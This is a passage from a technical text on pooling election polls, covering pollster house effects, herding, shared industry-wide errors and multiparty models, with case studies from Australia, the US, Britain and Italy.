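Graph also liked Jackman's preferred remedy of carrying biases over from past elections. *The 2010 election revisited* (2013), cross-posted from his blog to MacroBusiness, describes a plan to replace the zero in the zero-average rule with the pollsters' average bias over the last three or four elections. The current model still uses zero, although Australian polls have leaned towards Labor more often than not. In 2025 they greatly underestimated Labor's victory, so correcting for the historical lean would have increased their error.

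Pollsters try to fix their mistakes and sometimes overcorrect. De Stefano and colleagues cite research on France, where pollsters underestimated Jean-Marie Le Pen in the 2002 presidential election, adjusted their figures in 2007 and overestimated him. Their own Italian data are mixed on whether biases last. The firm SWG had relatively high figures for the Northern League and low ones for Silvio Berlusconi's party in all three elections studied. Another firm, Ipr, was fairly consistent apart from its figures for one party in 2008. The other two firms they compared across elections had no stable pattern.

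How persistent must a bias be to be worth correcting? Suppose that a firm's bias varies around zero from election to election with variance σ², and that the correlation between one election and the next is ρ. Without a correction, the mean squared error is σ². If the analyst subtracts the whole of the last bias, it is

2σ² × (1 − ρ)

Subtracting the whole of a pollster's bias at the last election brings the mean squared error below σ², the variance of the bias, only if ρ, the correlation between its biases at successive elections, is above 0.5. Subtracting a fraction ρ of the last bias is always better and leaves a mean squared error of σ² × (1 − ρ²). But when ρ is 0.5, this reduces the typical error by only 13%. Gelman agreed with a reader that a model could allow for some correlation between elections but wasn't sure how high it would be.

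### Rival estimates of pollster and industry bias

Researchers have measured house effects in two main ways. One is a regression with a separate term for each pollster, which estimates each firm's bias relative to a reference firm or to the average. The other is Jackman's method, which compares each firm's polls with an estimate of public opinion over time that is fixed to match the election result. De Stefano and colleagues find the second approach more appealing because it measures bias against the true vote, but object that it needs strong assumptions about how opinion changed.

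*Campaign trial heats as election forecasts* (Pickup and Johnston, 2008) used polls for the 2004 US presidential election to compare estimators of each firm's bias and of the bias of the industry as a whole. The aim was to find the method that gives the most precise estimates while being right on average. A third of the firms had large and significant biases. Campbell and Lewis-Beck put the number at three, which implies about nine firms in total. The industry as a whole nevertheless converged on the truth, so the rule that the firms' biases average to zero would have worked, although it had failed badly in Australia less than a month earlier.

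It can also work for one party and fail for another in the same election. Clarke and Whiteley, in *Voting Intentions During the 2015 UK General Election Campaign*, applied Jackman's model to 212 British polls by nine pollsters from January to May 2015. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. A positive figure means the polls overestimated the party. The averages across pollsters are calculated from their figures for each firm.

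| Party | Online polls | Telephone polls | Average of nine pollsters | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −4.4 | −3.9 | −4.2 | −6.2 (TNS), −2.3 (ICM) |
| Labour | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 (Ashcroft), 2.9 (Populus) |
| Liberal Democrats | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 (Opinium), 1.9 (ICM) |
| UKIP | 0.2 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −4.6 (ICM), 3.3 (Survation) |
| Greens | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 (Survation), 3.2 (Ipsos MORI) |

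All nine pollsters underestimated the Conservatives, so assuming that their biases averaged zero would have put the party 4.2 points too low. The pollsters differed far more on UKIP, an anti-EU party, with a spread of almost 8 points, but their errors partly cancelled and the same assumption would have been off by only 0.9 points. The amount of disagreement between pollsters does not reliably show how large their average error is.

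Each firm needs a separate house effect for each party, because its error can differ between parties. ICM, for example, had the smallest error for the Conservatives and the largest for UKIP. Clarke and Whiteley report that 38 of the 45 house effects are statistically significant, but these findings are not independent, because the nine estimates for each party depend on the same election result. A problem with using that result as the anchor would therefore affect all nine.

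The evidence on interview mode is less clear. The difference between online and telephone polls was significant for Labour and UKIP but not for the Conservatives. The official inquiry found no difference in accuracy between the two modes in the final polls. Both findings could be right if the modes differed for most of the campaign and converged at the end, but that would contradict the model's assumption that house effects are constant.

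### House effects that change over time

In a model with constant house effects, a change in a firm's methods may appear as a shift in opinion. Suppose three firms poll equally often and one of them changes its weighting, which adds 2 points to a party's share in its polls. The average of the polls rises by 0.7 points, and some of that rise will appear in the estimate of support.

Letting house effects drift from day to day makes the identification problem worse. If house effects are constant, an analyst can add only a constant to support and subtract it from every firm's house effect without changing the expected result of any poll. If they vary, the analyst can do the same with any path c_t, so even the shape of the track is uncertain. The model can then separate support from bias only by assuming that biases change more slowly than opinion does, or that they change at known times.

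Peter Ellis took the second option in Free Range Stats' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017). The pollster Reid Research had used only landlines until 2017, when it began to interview a quarter of its sample online. Ellis gave its polls an extra house effect from that year:

expected result = α_t + δ_j + η × z_i

Here z_i is 1 for Reid Research polls from 2017 and 0 for all others, and η is the change in bias, with a separate value for each party. The η values added seven unknowns to a model that already had over 20,000. Replacing a quarter of the sample with online respondents seems to have raised the National Party's share by about 1.5 points, with an interval from 0 to 3, and lowered Labour's by about one point. To raise National's share that much, the online respondents would have to be about 6 points more favourable to National than the people they replaced.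 That is possible, but the interval also allows a much smaller effect.

The estimate assumes that the other firms' biases stayed the same, since they are the standard of comparison. The adjustment barely changed Ellis's election forecast, and he concluded that house effects in New Zealand changed slowly enough to treat as constant. He was less confident about Australia in Free Range Stats' *House effects, herding, and the last few days before the election* (2019), where he called constant house effects a definite limitation of his model. He expected that letting them change would make his forecasts more uncertain.

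When a polling firm changes its method, Mark the Ballot treats the firm's later polls as a new series with its own house effect. Firms don't always announce such changes, so the model's routine checks compare each firm's polls with the estimated track. The checks flag results more than three standard deviations away, a change in the scatter, and a shift in the average between earlier and later polls. A new series has few polls at first, so the estimate of its house effect is uncertain when the analyst most needs it.

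Such checks will not detect drift that all firms share, as happened in Australia between 2016 and 2019, when the collective bias grew by 1.4 points. Graph also fitted a model anchored on both elections, which assumes no drift. The house effects then cannot match either the 1.7-point error at the first election or the 3.1-point error at the second. A compromise of 2.4, for example, would leave the line 0.7 points out at each end. In Graph's results, much of the adjustment occurred close to the two elections. He warned against reading these movements as real, because the drift could have happened at any time in the three years.

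### Do pollsters converge before an election?

De Stefano and colleagues studied how the disagreement between Italian pollsters changes as an election approaches. They used 46 polls from 2006, 46 from 2008 and 89 from 2013. Their basic model expresses the house effect in units of sampling error:

y = π + √(π(1 − π)/n) × (house effect + remaining error)

The term π is true support plus any bias that all the pollsters share. The model doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't need an election result. This is sufficient because the purpose was to measure how much the pollsters differ, not to estimate support.

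House effects contributed at least as much to the variation between polls as all the remaining error. They were larger in 2008 and larger still in 2013, when new parties such as the Five Star Movement stood. The likely reason is that pollsters weight by past vote, which helps little with a party that did not exist at the last election. Overall polling errors were also largest in 2013, but three elections are too few to establish a connection.

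For 2013, De Stefano and colleagues then replaced each constant house effect with a smooth curve. The spread between pollsters narrowed over time for three of the eight parties: the Democratic Party, Berlusconi's People of Freedom and Mario Monti's new Civic Choice. For the other five, the data were consistent with no change. The analysis covers only about a month, ending 20 days before the vote, because Italian law bans publishing polls shortly before an election and the analysis left out the unofficial polls from that period.

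Polls could converge for several reasons. As undecided voters make up their minds, pollsters have less to adjust for. Some early polls may have been propaganda. Pollsters may also adjust their figures towards those of their competitors. De Stefano and colleagues favour this last explanation, although they can't test it against the others with their model. Late polls deserve more trust if voters are settling, but if firms are copying one another, these polls contain less independent information than their number suggests and may converge on the wrong figure.

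### Splitting a bias into parts

Many firms in US presidential elections publish too few polls for a good estimate of their own bias, but they share methods with other firms. The model in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, which Gelman and others developed with *The Economist*, uses this. It works with logits, and the bias of each poll is a sum:

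bias = pollster effect + mode effect + population effect + time-varying bias

Polls conducted the same way, such as by live telephone interview, share a mode effect. The population effect depends on whether the poll covers all adults, registered voters or likely voters. The time-varying part allows for periods when one party's supporters are more willing to answer, and applies only to some pollsters, depending on how they weight their samples. It tends to return to zero, so it can describe only temporary distortions. The 2024 version of the model replaces the time-varying part with an adjustment for polls sponsored by one of the parties. The model also has an error for each state, shared by all polls there, and extra random error for each poll.

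This structure helps estimate the bias of new firms. If online polls have been a point too low for a candidate and polls of likely voters half a point too high, the model predicts that a new firm's online poll of likely voters will be half a point too low. With only a pollster effect, it would predict no bias.

The individual parts of a pollster's estimated bias are hard to interpret. If every firm uses a single mode, adding a constant to the online effect and subtracting it from the pollster effect of every online firm changes no prediction. Only the priors, which centre each part on zero, determine how the total is divided. Han, Gelman and Vehtari reran the model on the 2016 campaign and changed how strongly it assumes that states move together. That assumption has nothing to do with polling methods, but the estimated mode and population effects changed because they absorbed a conflict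 between the polls and the fundamentals forecast. The estimated mode effect is therefore not reliable evidence about telephone interviewing.

### Adding a poll without refitting the model

This model has about 14,000 unknowns and its equations are not linear, so the simple Kalman update does not apply. Analysts usually rerun the whole simulation whenever a poll arrives or they change an assumption. Han and colleagues instead reuse the draws from the last full run. Each draw is a complete set of values for support, house effects and the other unknowns, and a new poll makes some draws more credible than others.

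Suppose, for example, that there are only three draws, with support at 49%, 50% and 51%, and that the house effect is zero. A new poll of 1,400 people reports 52%. That result is most likely under the third draw, and reweighting gives the draws weights of 0.07, 0.28 and 0.65. This raises the estimate from 50.0% to 50.6% without a new simulation.

Repeated reweighting eventually leaves a few draws with nearly all the weight. The method therefore has four steps:

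1. Start with 1,000 equally weighted draws from the last full run.
2. Introduce the new poll gradually, by raising its likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1, and update the weights at each step.
3. Calculate the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of a draw. In the small example it is 2.0 out of 3.
4. If it falls below half the number of draws, pick a new set of draws in proportion to their weights, and run a few rounds of ordinary simulation from each so that they spread out again.

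The slow simulation runs only when the old draws no longer represent the new estimate well. In four tests of 30 steps each, the method took less computing time than refitting the model at every step, and its results for the vast majority of the unknowns differed negligibly from those of a full refit. The method can fail if a poll is so surprising that none of the old draws come close to fitting it, so the program warns the user to take smaller steps when the weights on the draws are becoming too uneven.

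The same technique can show how the estimates would change under a different prior on the house effects. The analyst multiplies each draw's weight by the draw's probability under the new prior and divides by its probability under the old one. Comparing several assumptions about the average bias this way takes a fraction of the computing time needed to refit the model for each, although the analyst still cannot tell from the polls which assumption is right.

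## Errors that all pollsters share

If every pollster fails to reach the same kind of voter, their polls contain a shared polling error that averaging does not remove. Extra polls make the average look more certain but do not reduce this error.

### What a shared error does to the margin

Take polls of 1,500 people each, with a party near 50%. One poll has a standard error of 1.29 points, and the average of ten has a standard error of 1.29/√10 = 0.41. Now suppose that all the polls also share an error that varies from election to election with a standard deviation of 2 points. It is independent of the sampling error, so the variances add:

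total standard error = √(0.41² + 2²) = 2.04

| Polls pooled | Sampling error alone | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

Ten polls with 15,000 interviews in total are then about as accurate as one unbiased random sample of 600 people. An analyst who ignores the shared error would report a margin of error of 0.8 points, but an interval that narrow contains the true share only about 30% of the time. If the pooled estimate were 52%, the analyst would be practically certain that the party was ahead, although the correct probability would be about 84%.

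### How large the errors are

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of the campaign with the results of 608 US state-level races between 1998 and 2014. They measured the errors in percentage points of the two-party vote.

| Office | Typical error | Expected from sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average size of the shared error |
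|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

Large errors in single polls would do little harm if they cancelled out in the average. To see whether they do, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls in each race and compared these averages with averages of simulated polls. Even when they gave the simulated polls twice the normal sampling variance, the real averages missed by more. They then fitted a model with two equations:

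logit(expected poll result) = logit(vote) + a + b × days to the election

variance of a poll = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Here a is the error that all polls in a race share on election day, and b lets that error change steadily over the three weeks. The excess variance τ² is the scatter between polls beyond sampling error, including house effects, which the model doesn't estimate separately. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tested the model on simulated polls with no shared error, it estimated an average shared error of only 0.2 points, so the figures in the table are not an artefact of the method. If shared errors follow a normal distribution, average sizes of 2.1 and 1.2 points correspond to standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.5, so the 2 points in the example are realistic.

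If the polls for senator in a state overestimated one party, the polls for president or governor there tended to overestimate it as well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout affects all their polls. Voters changing their minds late is a less likely cause, because polls from a month before the vote were about as accurate as polls from the last week. The shared errors did not grow over the period, although response rates fell from 36% to 9% between 1998 and 2012.

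Because this model allows support to change only in a straight line, it can count other movements as polling error. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* replaces the line with a random walk that runs backward from the election result. If a poll's sample is large enough to ignore sampling error, its difference from the result then has a variance of τ² + tω² around the shared error, where t is the number of days before the vote. With τ at 1 point and ω at 0.3, the variance is 5.5 for a poll taken 50 days before the vote and 1.1 for one taken the day before. The model therefore gives early polls less weight when opinion is volatile.

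The study applied both models to presidential elections from 2004 to 2020 and Senate elections from 1992 to 2020. The straight-line model's estimates of the shared errors were about 10% too extreme in presidential races and 25% too extreme in Senate races. In 30% of state presidential contests, its estimate of which candidate the polls had favoured changed with the number of days of polls included. With the more flexible random walk, this happened in 17%. The random-walk estimates still showed that polls overstated the Democrats by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020.

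### Swings caused by who answers

A shared error can also change during a campaign. Suppose that 52% of voters support candidate A and 48% support B, and that 10% of each group answer polls. If a bad week for A lowers the response rate among A's supporters to 9%, A's share in the polls falls to 49.4%, although nobody has changed their mind. The fall appears in every poll that doesn't correct for it. A Kalman filter will treat the fall as real movement, because it assumes that errors in different polls are independent.

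Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, found such a swing after the first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney on 3 October 2012. Obama led by 51% to 42% in a Pew poll in mid-September, but the next Pew poll, just after the debate, had the candidates tied on 46%. The share who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for John McCain rose by the same amount. Either the debate had changed people's memories as well as their intentions, or different people were answering. The polls can't show which, because each used a new sample.

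A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can help separate changes of opinion from changes in who responds. Gelman and colleagues used daily surveys on the Xbox gaming platform and analysed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. These respondents were 93% male and mostly under 30, so the researchers estimated support separately for thousands of demographic groups and weighted the groups to match the 2008 electorate. With this adjustment, Obama's support fell by six points in four days, much as it did in the media polls. When they also adjusted for party identification, ideology and 2008 vote, all of which respondents had stated before the debate, the fall shrank to between 2 and 3 points. Only 0.5% of voters had switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% had switched the other way.

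An Xbox panel is an unusual sample of the electorate, but a second panel, run by the research organisation RAND, supports the finding. RAND paid its respondents, and about 80% of them answered each time, so the mix of people hardly changed. After the debate, Obama's share of the two-party vote fell only to 51% in the RAND panel, while in Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%.

By the third debate, less than three weeks later, Democrats were answering the Xbox surveys at their earlier rate again. This weakens the objection that the swing carried real information because people too discouraged to answer a poll may also be less likely to vote. An analyst who pools published polls can't repeat the correction, because it requires the individual answers.

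### Australia in 2019

Australian polls had a good record before 2019. Bonham (2019), in *The Miracle Is Over*, recalls that the final Newspoll put Labor's two-party-preferred vote at 52% in 2007, when it won 52.7%, and at 50.2% in 2010, when it won 50.1%. In 2019 all five final polls had Labor ahead, but the Coalition won with 51.5%. The polls overestimated Labor's share by an average of 2.9 points.

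The polls' two-party figures were also remarkably close, all within a single point of one another according to Armarium Interreta's *Causes of the 2019 Australian polling failure* (2021). This led to suspicions of herding, in which pollsters adjust or withhold results that differ from those of their competitors. Pollsters have an incentive to herd because they attract less blame for an error that their competitors also make.

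Jackman tested for herding with the 226 polls from his model of the 2019 election. Six companies conducted them: Essential 108, Newspoll 61, Ipsos 18, ReachTEL 15, and Roy Morgan and YouGov 12 each. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a number of days before the election, and assume that support did not change in that time and equalled the election result.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the actual polls from those days.
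3. Simulate a result for each poll by drawing from a normal distribution with variance p(1 − p)/n, and round it as the pollster did.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the simulated polls, and repeat the simulation many times.
5. Count how often the simulated polls are more spread out than the real ones. If they nearly always are, the real polls are too close together to be independent random samples.

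Jackman repeated the test for different numbers of days and found strong evidence that the polls were too close together, both for the Coalition's first preferences and for the two-party-preferred share. The test measures only how far polls differ from one another, so it can't detect an error that shifts them all equally.

Polls can agree closely even if pollsters don't copy each other. Weighting a sample by past vote makes polls more alike because it removes much of the chance variation in how many supporters of each party a sample contains. Assuming fixed preference flows has a similar effect on the two-party share. If every minor-party voter counts as 0.61 of a Labor vote instead of 0 or 1, the sampling variance is about a third lower at the vote shares of 2025. Armarium Interreta describes a more troubling possibility, that a pollster whose result looks implausible tries other defensible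 assumptions until the figure is closer to the rest.

Herding alone also can't explain an error of 2.9 points. Suppose that ten firms each poll 1,500 people, and that each firm after the first publishes the midpoint between its own result and the average of the polls already out. The first poll then gets 35% of the weight in the final average instead of 10%, but the standard error of the average rises only from 0.41 to 0.54 points. Herding can produce a large miss only if the figures that pollsters move towards are wrong for some other reason. Armarium Interreta notes that the polls were also too close together in 2016, when the result was close to their average.

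### Australia in 2025

Six years later the polls erred in the other direction. Labor won 55.2% of the two-party-preferred vote, more than any of the ten final polls had shown. Goot's *The polls* lists them as follows.

| Pollster | Days before the vote | Respondents | Labor, first preferences | Labor, two-party-preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | 1 | 1,368 | 33.0 | 53.0 |
| Freshwater | 2 | 2,055 | 33.0 | 51.5 |
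| Ipsos | 2 | 2,574 | 29.5 | 51.0 |
| Newspoll | 2 | 1,270 | 33.0 | 52.5 |
| YouGov | 2 | 3,003 | 31.1 | 52.2 |
| DemosAU | 3 | 4,100 | 31.0 | 52.0 |
| RedBridge/Accent | 4 | 1,011 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
| Spectre | 5 | 2,000 | 31.0 | 53.0 |
| Resolve | 5 | 2,010 | 31.0 | 53.0 |
| Essential | 6 | 2,163 | 32.0 | 52.1 |
| Average | | | 31.9 | 52.3 |
| Result | | | 34.6 | 55.2 |

Weighting these polls by sample size gives 52.2% for Labor, with a sampling margin of error of about 0.7 points. Labor's actual share was 3 points higher.

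Pooling models did no better. The Guardian's *The polls point to a Labor win* (2025) put Labor on 51.5%. Luke Mansillo's model, which produced the estimate, adjusted for pollsters having overestimated Labor in 2019 and 2022. This lowered its figure for Labor's first preferences when the polls were already too low. Mark the Ballot's *Polling Update* (2025) reports a Bayesian estimate of 52.1% and a plain average of 52.5% for the polls since 1 April. The blog had warned in the last week of the campaign that the polls were suspiciously close together, which raised the risk of an error. When asked, its author agreed that they could be herding towards too low a figure for Labor.

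The polls were a better guide to the direction of Labor's support than to its level. In *Backfire*, Jackman (2025) agrees that they underestimated Labor but argues that the party's recovery during 2025 was real. In an Australian National University panel, Labor's first-preference share among voters rose from 29.6% in January and February to 33.7% in March.

One of the explanations Goot considers for the miss is a late swing to Labor, which Freshwater's chief executive blamed. The five polls that finished one or two days before the vote averaged 52.0% for Labor, lower than the 52.6% in the five earlier ones, so any such swing must have come in the final day or so. A change of 3 points in one day would be ten times a typical daily shock of 0.3 points.

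The way pollsters allocated preferences explains little of the error. The polls underestimated Labor's first preferences by 2.7 points and its two-party share by 2.9, so nearly all of the error was in the first preferences. Sampling error would have put some polls above the result and some below.

More plausible causes are coverage, nonresponse and the treatment of undecided voters. The pollsters relied heavily on online panels, and about 15% of the electorate has no internet access, according to *Right winner, wrong margin* (Goot 2025). People who refuse to take part may also vote differently from participants of the same age and education, and weighting can't correct for this. Four firms dropped respondents who were still undecided, while Ipsos assigned them to the party they had supported in 2022. Ipsos was among the least accurate, but Goot finds it unclear whether the treatment of undecided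 voters mattered.

Goot also considers herding. After the 2019 election, one pollster admitted withholding a poll because it differed from the others. For 2025, Goot thinks it more likely that pollsters shared the assumption, common among politicians and journalists, that Labor could not win by much when the cost of living was rising so fast.

The spread of the ten polls supports Goot's doubts about herding. Their two-party figures have a standard deviation of 0.70 points, compared with about 1.16 for simple random samples of the same sizes. A spread that small would occur by chance about 6% of the time, or nearly 20% if all the pollsters used fixed preference flows. Labor's first-preference figures have a standard deviation of 1.37 points, more than the 1.11 expected from sampling. Since most of the error arose in these first-preference figures, herding was probably not the main cause. A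 shared assumption could have influenced how pollsters weighted their samples, but Goot has no direct evidence that it did.

### HuffPost's forecast for 2016

The US news site HuffPost used a filter like Jackman's to forecast the 2016 presidential election. HuffPost (2016) describes a Bayesian Kalman filter that the site had used since 2010, but does not mention Jackman. The model estimated a daily trend by simulation and weighted polls by sample size, capped at 3,000. It allowed a 5% chance that a candidate's support would move by more than 1.5 points in a day, which corresponds to a daily volatility of about 0.8 points.

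To get a forecast, HuffPost extended the trend in each state to election day, added uncertainty for undecided voters and simulated the election 10 million times. On the morning of the vote, HuffPost's *It’s Finally Election Day, And Things Look Good For Democrats* (2016) gave Hillary Clinton a 98.2% chance of winning and predicted that she would get 323 of the 538 electoral votes. She lost, and the forecast had the wrong winner in Florida, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

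The margins of error for individual states were too small. In New Hampshire, the simulations gave a margin of 2.1 points on Clinton's lead, and HuffPost added 2.5 because 7.5% of voters were undecided. In Pennsylvania, she led by 4.5 points with a margin of 3.6, which implies a 99% chance of winning there. The presidential races that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied suggest a shared error with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on a candidate's share, or 3 points on the lead. Adding that error would have lowered her chance in Pennsylvania to about 90%.

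The simulations allowed for correlation between states, as HuffPost explained before the vote. But correlation determines only how often a candidate loses several states together, so it can't correct probabilities that are already too high in each state.

HuffPost's forecaster wrote after the election that the polls had been wrong and that the model's structure was not the problem. But the assumption that the polls had no common error was part of that structure. In the same article, the forecaster conceded that Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight had been right about the possibility of errors "all in the same direction". Drew Linzer's final forecast, like HuffPost's, gave Clinton 323 electoral votes, but Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* reports that Linzer's forecast gave Donald Trump a 12% chance of winning, about six times as high as HuffPost's.

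### Adding a shared-error term

The usual remedy is to add the shared error to the measurement equation as a separate unknown, b:

y_i = α_t + δ_j + b + sampling error

b ~ N(0, σ_b²)

Like the overall level of support, the shared error b can't be estimated from the current campaign's polls, so without an anchor the uncertainty about b stays as large as the analyst first assumed. If polls are the only evidence, one can run the filter as usual and add σ_b², the variance assumed for b, to the variance of the filter's final estimate.

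The shared error term also changes the central forecast when the model includes a fundamentals forecast. Suppose the polls on election day give 51% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the fundamentals give 54% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Without a shared error, the polls get 96% of the weight and the forecast is 51.1%. If the shared error has a standard deviation σ_b of 2 points, the polls get 67% of the weight and the forecast is 52.0%.

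The state errors in *The Economist*'s model are terms of this kind. In *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election* (2020), the equation for a state poll is

logit(expected result) = support + poll adjustments + error of this poll + error of this state

For a national poll, the model uses the average of the state errors, weighted by each state's share of the electorate.

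The size of σ_b has to come from past elections, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest using historical averages. But each election provides only one shared error, however many polls are taken. Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, adapt the model for several parties and apply it to 5,240 German polls since 1994, but Germany held only eight federal elections between 1994 and 2021. The 179 presidential races in the US data come from only four election years, and errors in different states in the same year are not independent. According to *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), the bias in the next presidential election, in 2016, was much higher than before, and a sizeable part of the increase came from an unusually large number of undecided voters.

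A short record can make the shared error look too small, as it did in Australia before 2019. In the honeymoon study's figures for the four elections from 2007 to 2016, the average of the final polls missed the two-party vote by 1.2, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points. If errors average zero in the long run, these misses give an estimate of 0.9 points for σ_b, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.7. Adding the misses of 2019 and 2025 doubles the estimate to 1.8. An analyst using the first estimate would have given the 2019 polls a 95% margin of 1.8 points for shared error. Allowing for the uncertainty in an estimate from only four elections would have widened the margin to 2.6 points, but the actual error was 2.9.

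## Separate filters for each party, and making shares sum to one

The simplest way to extend Jackman's model to three or more parties is to fit it to each party's share separately. This usually gives reasonable estimates for each party, but it misstates the uncertainty about one party's lead over another, and the estimated shares may not add up to 100%.

### One model per party

Jackman applied his model to the Coalition's first preferences as well as to its two-party-preferred share. A party-by-party analysis applies the model to every party separately, so each has its own latent support, daily volatility and set of house effects. Mark Pickup and Richard Johnston took this approach to the Canadian federal elections of 2004 and 2006 in *Campaign Trial Heats as Electoral Information* (2007). Canada has no two-party-preferred count, and four parties won seats at both elections, so a single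 share could not describe the contest.

Two teams did the same for the British general election of 2010. Hix and Vivyan (2010), in *Hix-Vivyan election prediction, from polls up to 2 March*, adapted Jackman's method to estimate a national share for each party, and corrected each polling firm's results for their usual difference from the average of all firms. The table gives their estimates from *Still a Hung Parliament* (2010), *Tories Still Short of a Majority* (2010), *Two days to go* and *Election night scenarios*. They published no figure for the smaller parties, so the last column is 100% minus the shares they did publish.

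| Polls up to | Conservatives | Labour | Liberal Democrats | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 36.5 | 30.5 | 20.2 | 12.8 |
| 26 April | 33.3 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 May | 34.6 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 10.3 |
| 5 May | 35.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Plain average of nine final polls | 35.6 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 9.6 |
| Result | 37 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

The final estimate was 3.4 points too high for the Liberal Democrats and 2.4 points too low for Labour. It was almost identical to a plain average of the nine final polls, which the British Polling Council (2010) listed after the election. This was expected, because Hix and Vivyan assumed that the pollsters were right on average. All nine had overestimated the Liberal Democrats, so the pooled estimate did too. Its average error across the four columns, which is the Council's measure, was about 2.0 points, larger than that of four of the nine polls.

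*General Election projection*, by Ford, Jennings and colleagues, anchored house effects on the 2005 election result and allowed for sample sizes and design effects. They found that house effects were fairly small and had shrunk since 1997. British polls had tended to overestimate Labour in the past, but in 2010 every firm underestimated it.

Fisher, Ford and colleagues (2011) set out the full method in *From polls to votes to seats*. They pooled the polls, used the historical relationship between polls and results to forecast how opinion might change before election day, and then converted votes into seats. Fisher later judged that adjusted polls had been the most successful way to forecast the 2010 election, despite the error on the Liberal Democrats.

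After the election, an overlapping team used a state-space model to look for the source of that error. *Why did the polls overestimate Liberal Democrat support?* (Pickup, Matthews and colleagues, 2011) found robust evidence of the overestimate but none of a late swing away from the party. It also found no significant association between the overestimate and any of the pollsters' methodological choices.

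Neither Hix and Vivyan nor Ford and colleagues mention rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. *Combining national and constituency polling for forecasting*, a later paper by Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, uses log-ratios to make the shares do so in its model for the 2015 election.

Daniel Walther's *Picking the winner(s)* (2015) applied dynamic linear models, a family that includes the random walk plus noise, to elections in Germany and Sweden. According to Doskočilová's *Forecasting Election Results in the Czech Republic* (2019), the approach also works well for new parties, while a fundamentals forecast needs past results. In countries with coalition governments, it is also unclear which governing party should benefit from a good economy.

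Doskočilová filtered the polls for the Czech election of October 2017 and compared the estimates with forecasts from betting odds. The odds were more accurate just before the vote, but they had an advantage because Czech law bans the publication of polls in the last three days, while odds can still change.

Rawicz (2022), in *Forecasting Elections in a Multiparty System*, calls a model "marginal" if it treats each candidate's share separately and "joint" if it treats all the shares together. Rawicz tried both on presidential elections in Portugal and Brazil and judged both sets of results very acceptable. The two would probably differ little in their results for a single candidate's share.

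### Leads and combined shares

The two kinds of model differ more on questions that involve several parties, because the sampling errors in the parties' shares are linked.

To calculate the size of this effect, let X_A equal 1 if a respondent chooses party A and 0 otherwise, and define X_B in the same way for party B. Nobody can choose both, so the product X_A × X_B is always 0, and the covariance for one respondent is 0 − p_A × p_B. For the shares in a poll of n independent respondents, it is

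covariance = −p_A × p_B/n

The variance of A's lead over B is the sum of the variances of their two shares minus twice the covariance. The variance of their combined share is the same sum plus twice the covariance. In a poll of 1,000 people with A on 35% and B on 30%, the variances are 2.275 and 2.100 in squared percentage points, and the covariance is −1.05.

| Quantity | Standard deviation, ignoring the covariance | True standard deviation |
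|---|---|---|
| Lead of A over B | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Combined share of A and B | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The two parties have a combined share of 65%, and the usual formula for a single share of that size also gives 1.5 points.

Separate models therefore make leads look too certain and combined shares too uncertain. If A's estimated lead is five points, an analyst who ignores the covariance would put the chance that B is ahead at 0.8%, but the correct figure is 2.5%.

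Adding polls makes each estimate more precise but does not correct the interval for the lead. The two sampling errors have a correlation of −0.48. If real shifts in support have the same correlation, so do the errors in the filtered estimates, however many polls go into them, and the interval stays 18% too narrow.

House effects are linked too. If a pollster's shares and the true shares both add up to 100%, the pollster's biases for the different parties must add up to zero. In 2010 the final polls overestimated the Liberal Democrats by 3.4 points on average, so they must have underestimated the combined share of the other parties by the same amount. Separate models for each party estimate each bias independently and don't use this constraint.

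### When the total stays at 100%

Suppose that the current estimates m_j add up to 100% and that a new poll's shares y_j do too. If every party has the same gain K, the new total is

Σ [m_j + K × (y_j − m_j)] = 100 + K × (100 − 100) = 100

The prediction step of a random walk leaves the estimates unchanged, so the total stays at 100% throughout the campaign. If the estimates add up to 98% at first, equal gains also correct the error, because each poll closes a fraction K of the gap.

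The shares in a published poll do not always sum to 100%. In 2010 the rounded shares in Harris's final poll summed to 101%, as did the rounded shares in the election result. With a gain of 0.2, such a poll raises the total of the estimated shares by 0.2 points, and later polls bring it back down.

If the gains differ, the new total is

100 + Σ K_j × (y_j − m_j)

The prediction errors still sum to zero across parties, but they usually do not after each is multiplied by its party's gain, because the gains differ. A small party's share has less sampling error than a large party's, so if the two are equally volatile, the small party has the higher gain.

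An example shows how far the total can move. Four parties have 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% support, each with a daily volatility of 0.3 points. A poll of 1,000 people comes out every day. Support then shifts suddenly towards the two smaller parties. To isolate the effect of the Kalman gains, assume each new poll matches true support exactly and the gains stay constant.

| Party | Old support | New support | Gain | Estimate after four polls | Rescaled estimate |
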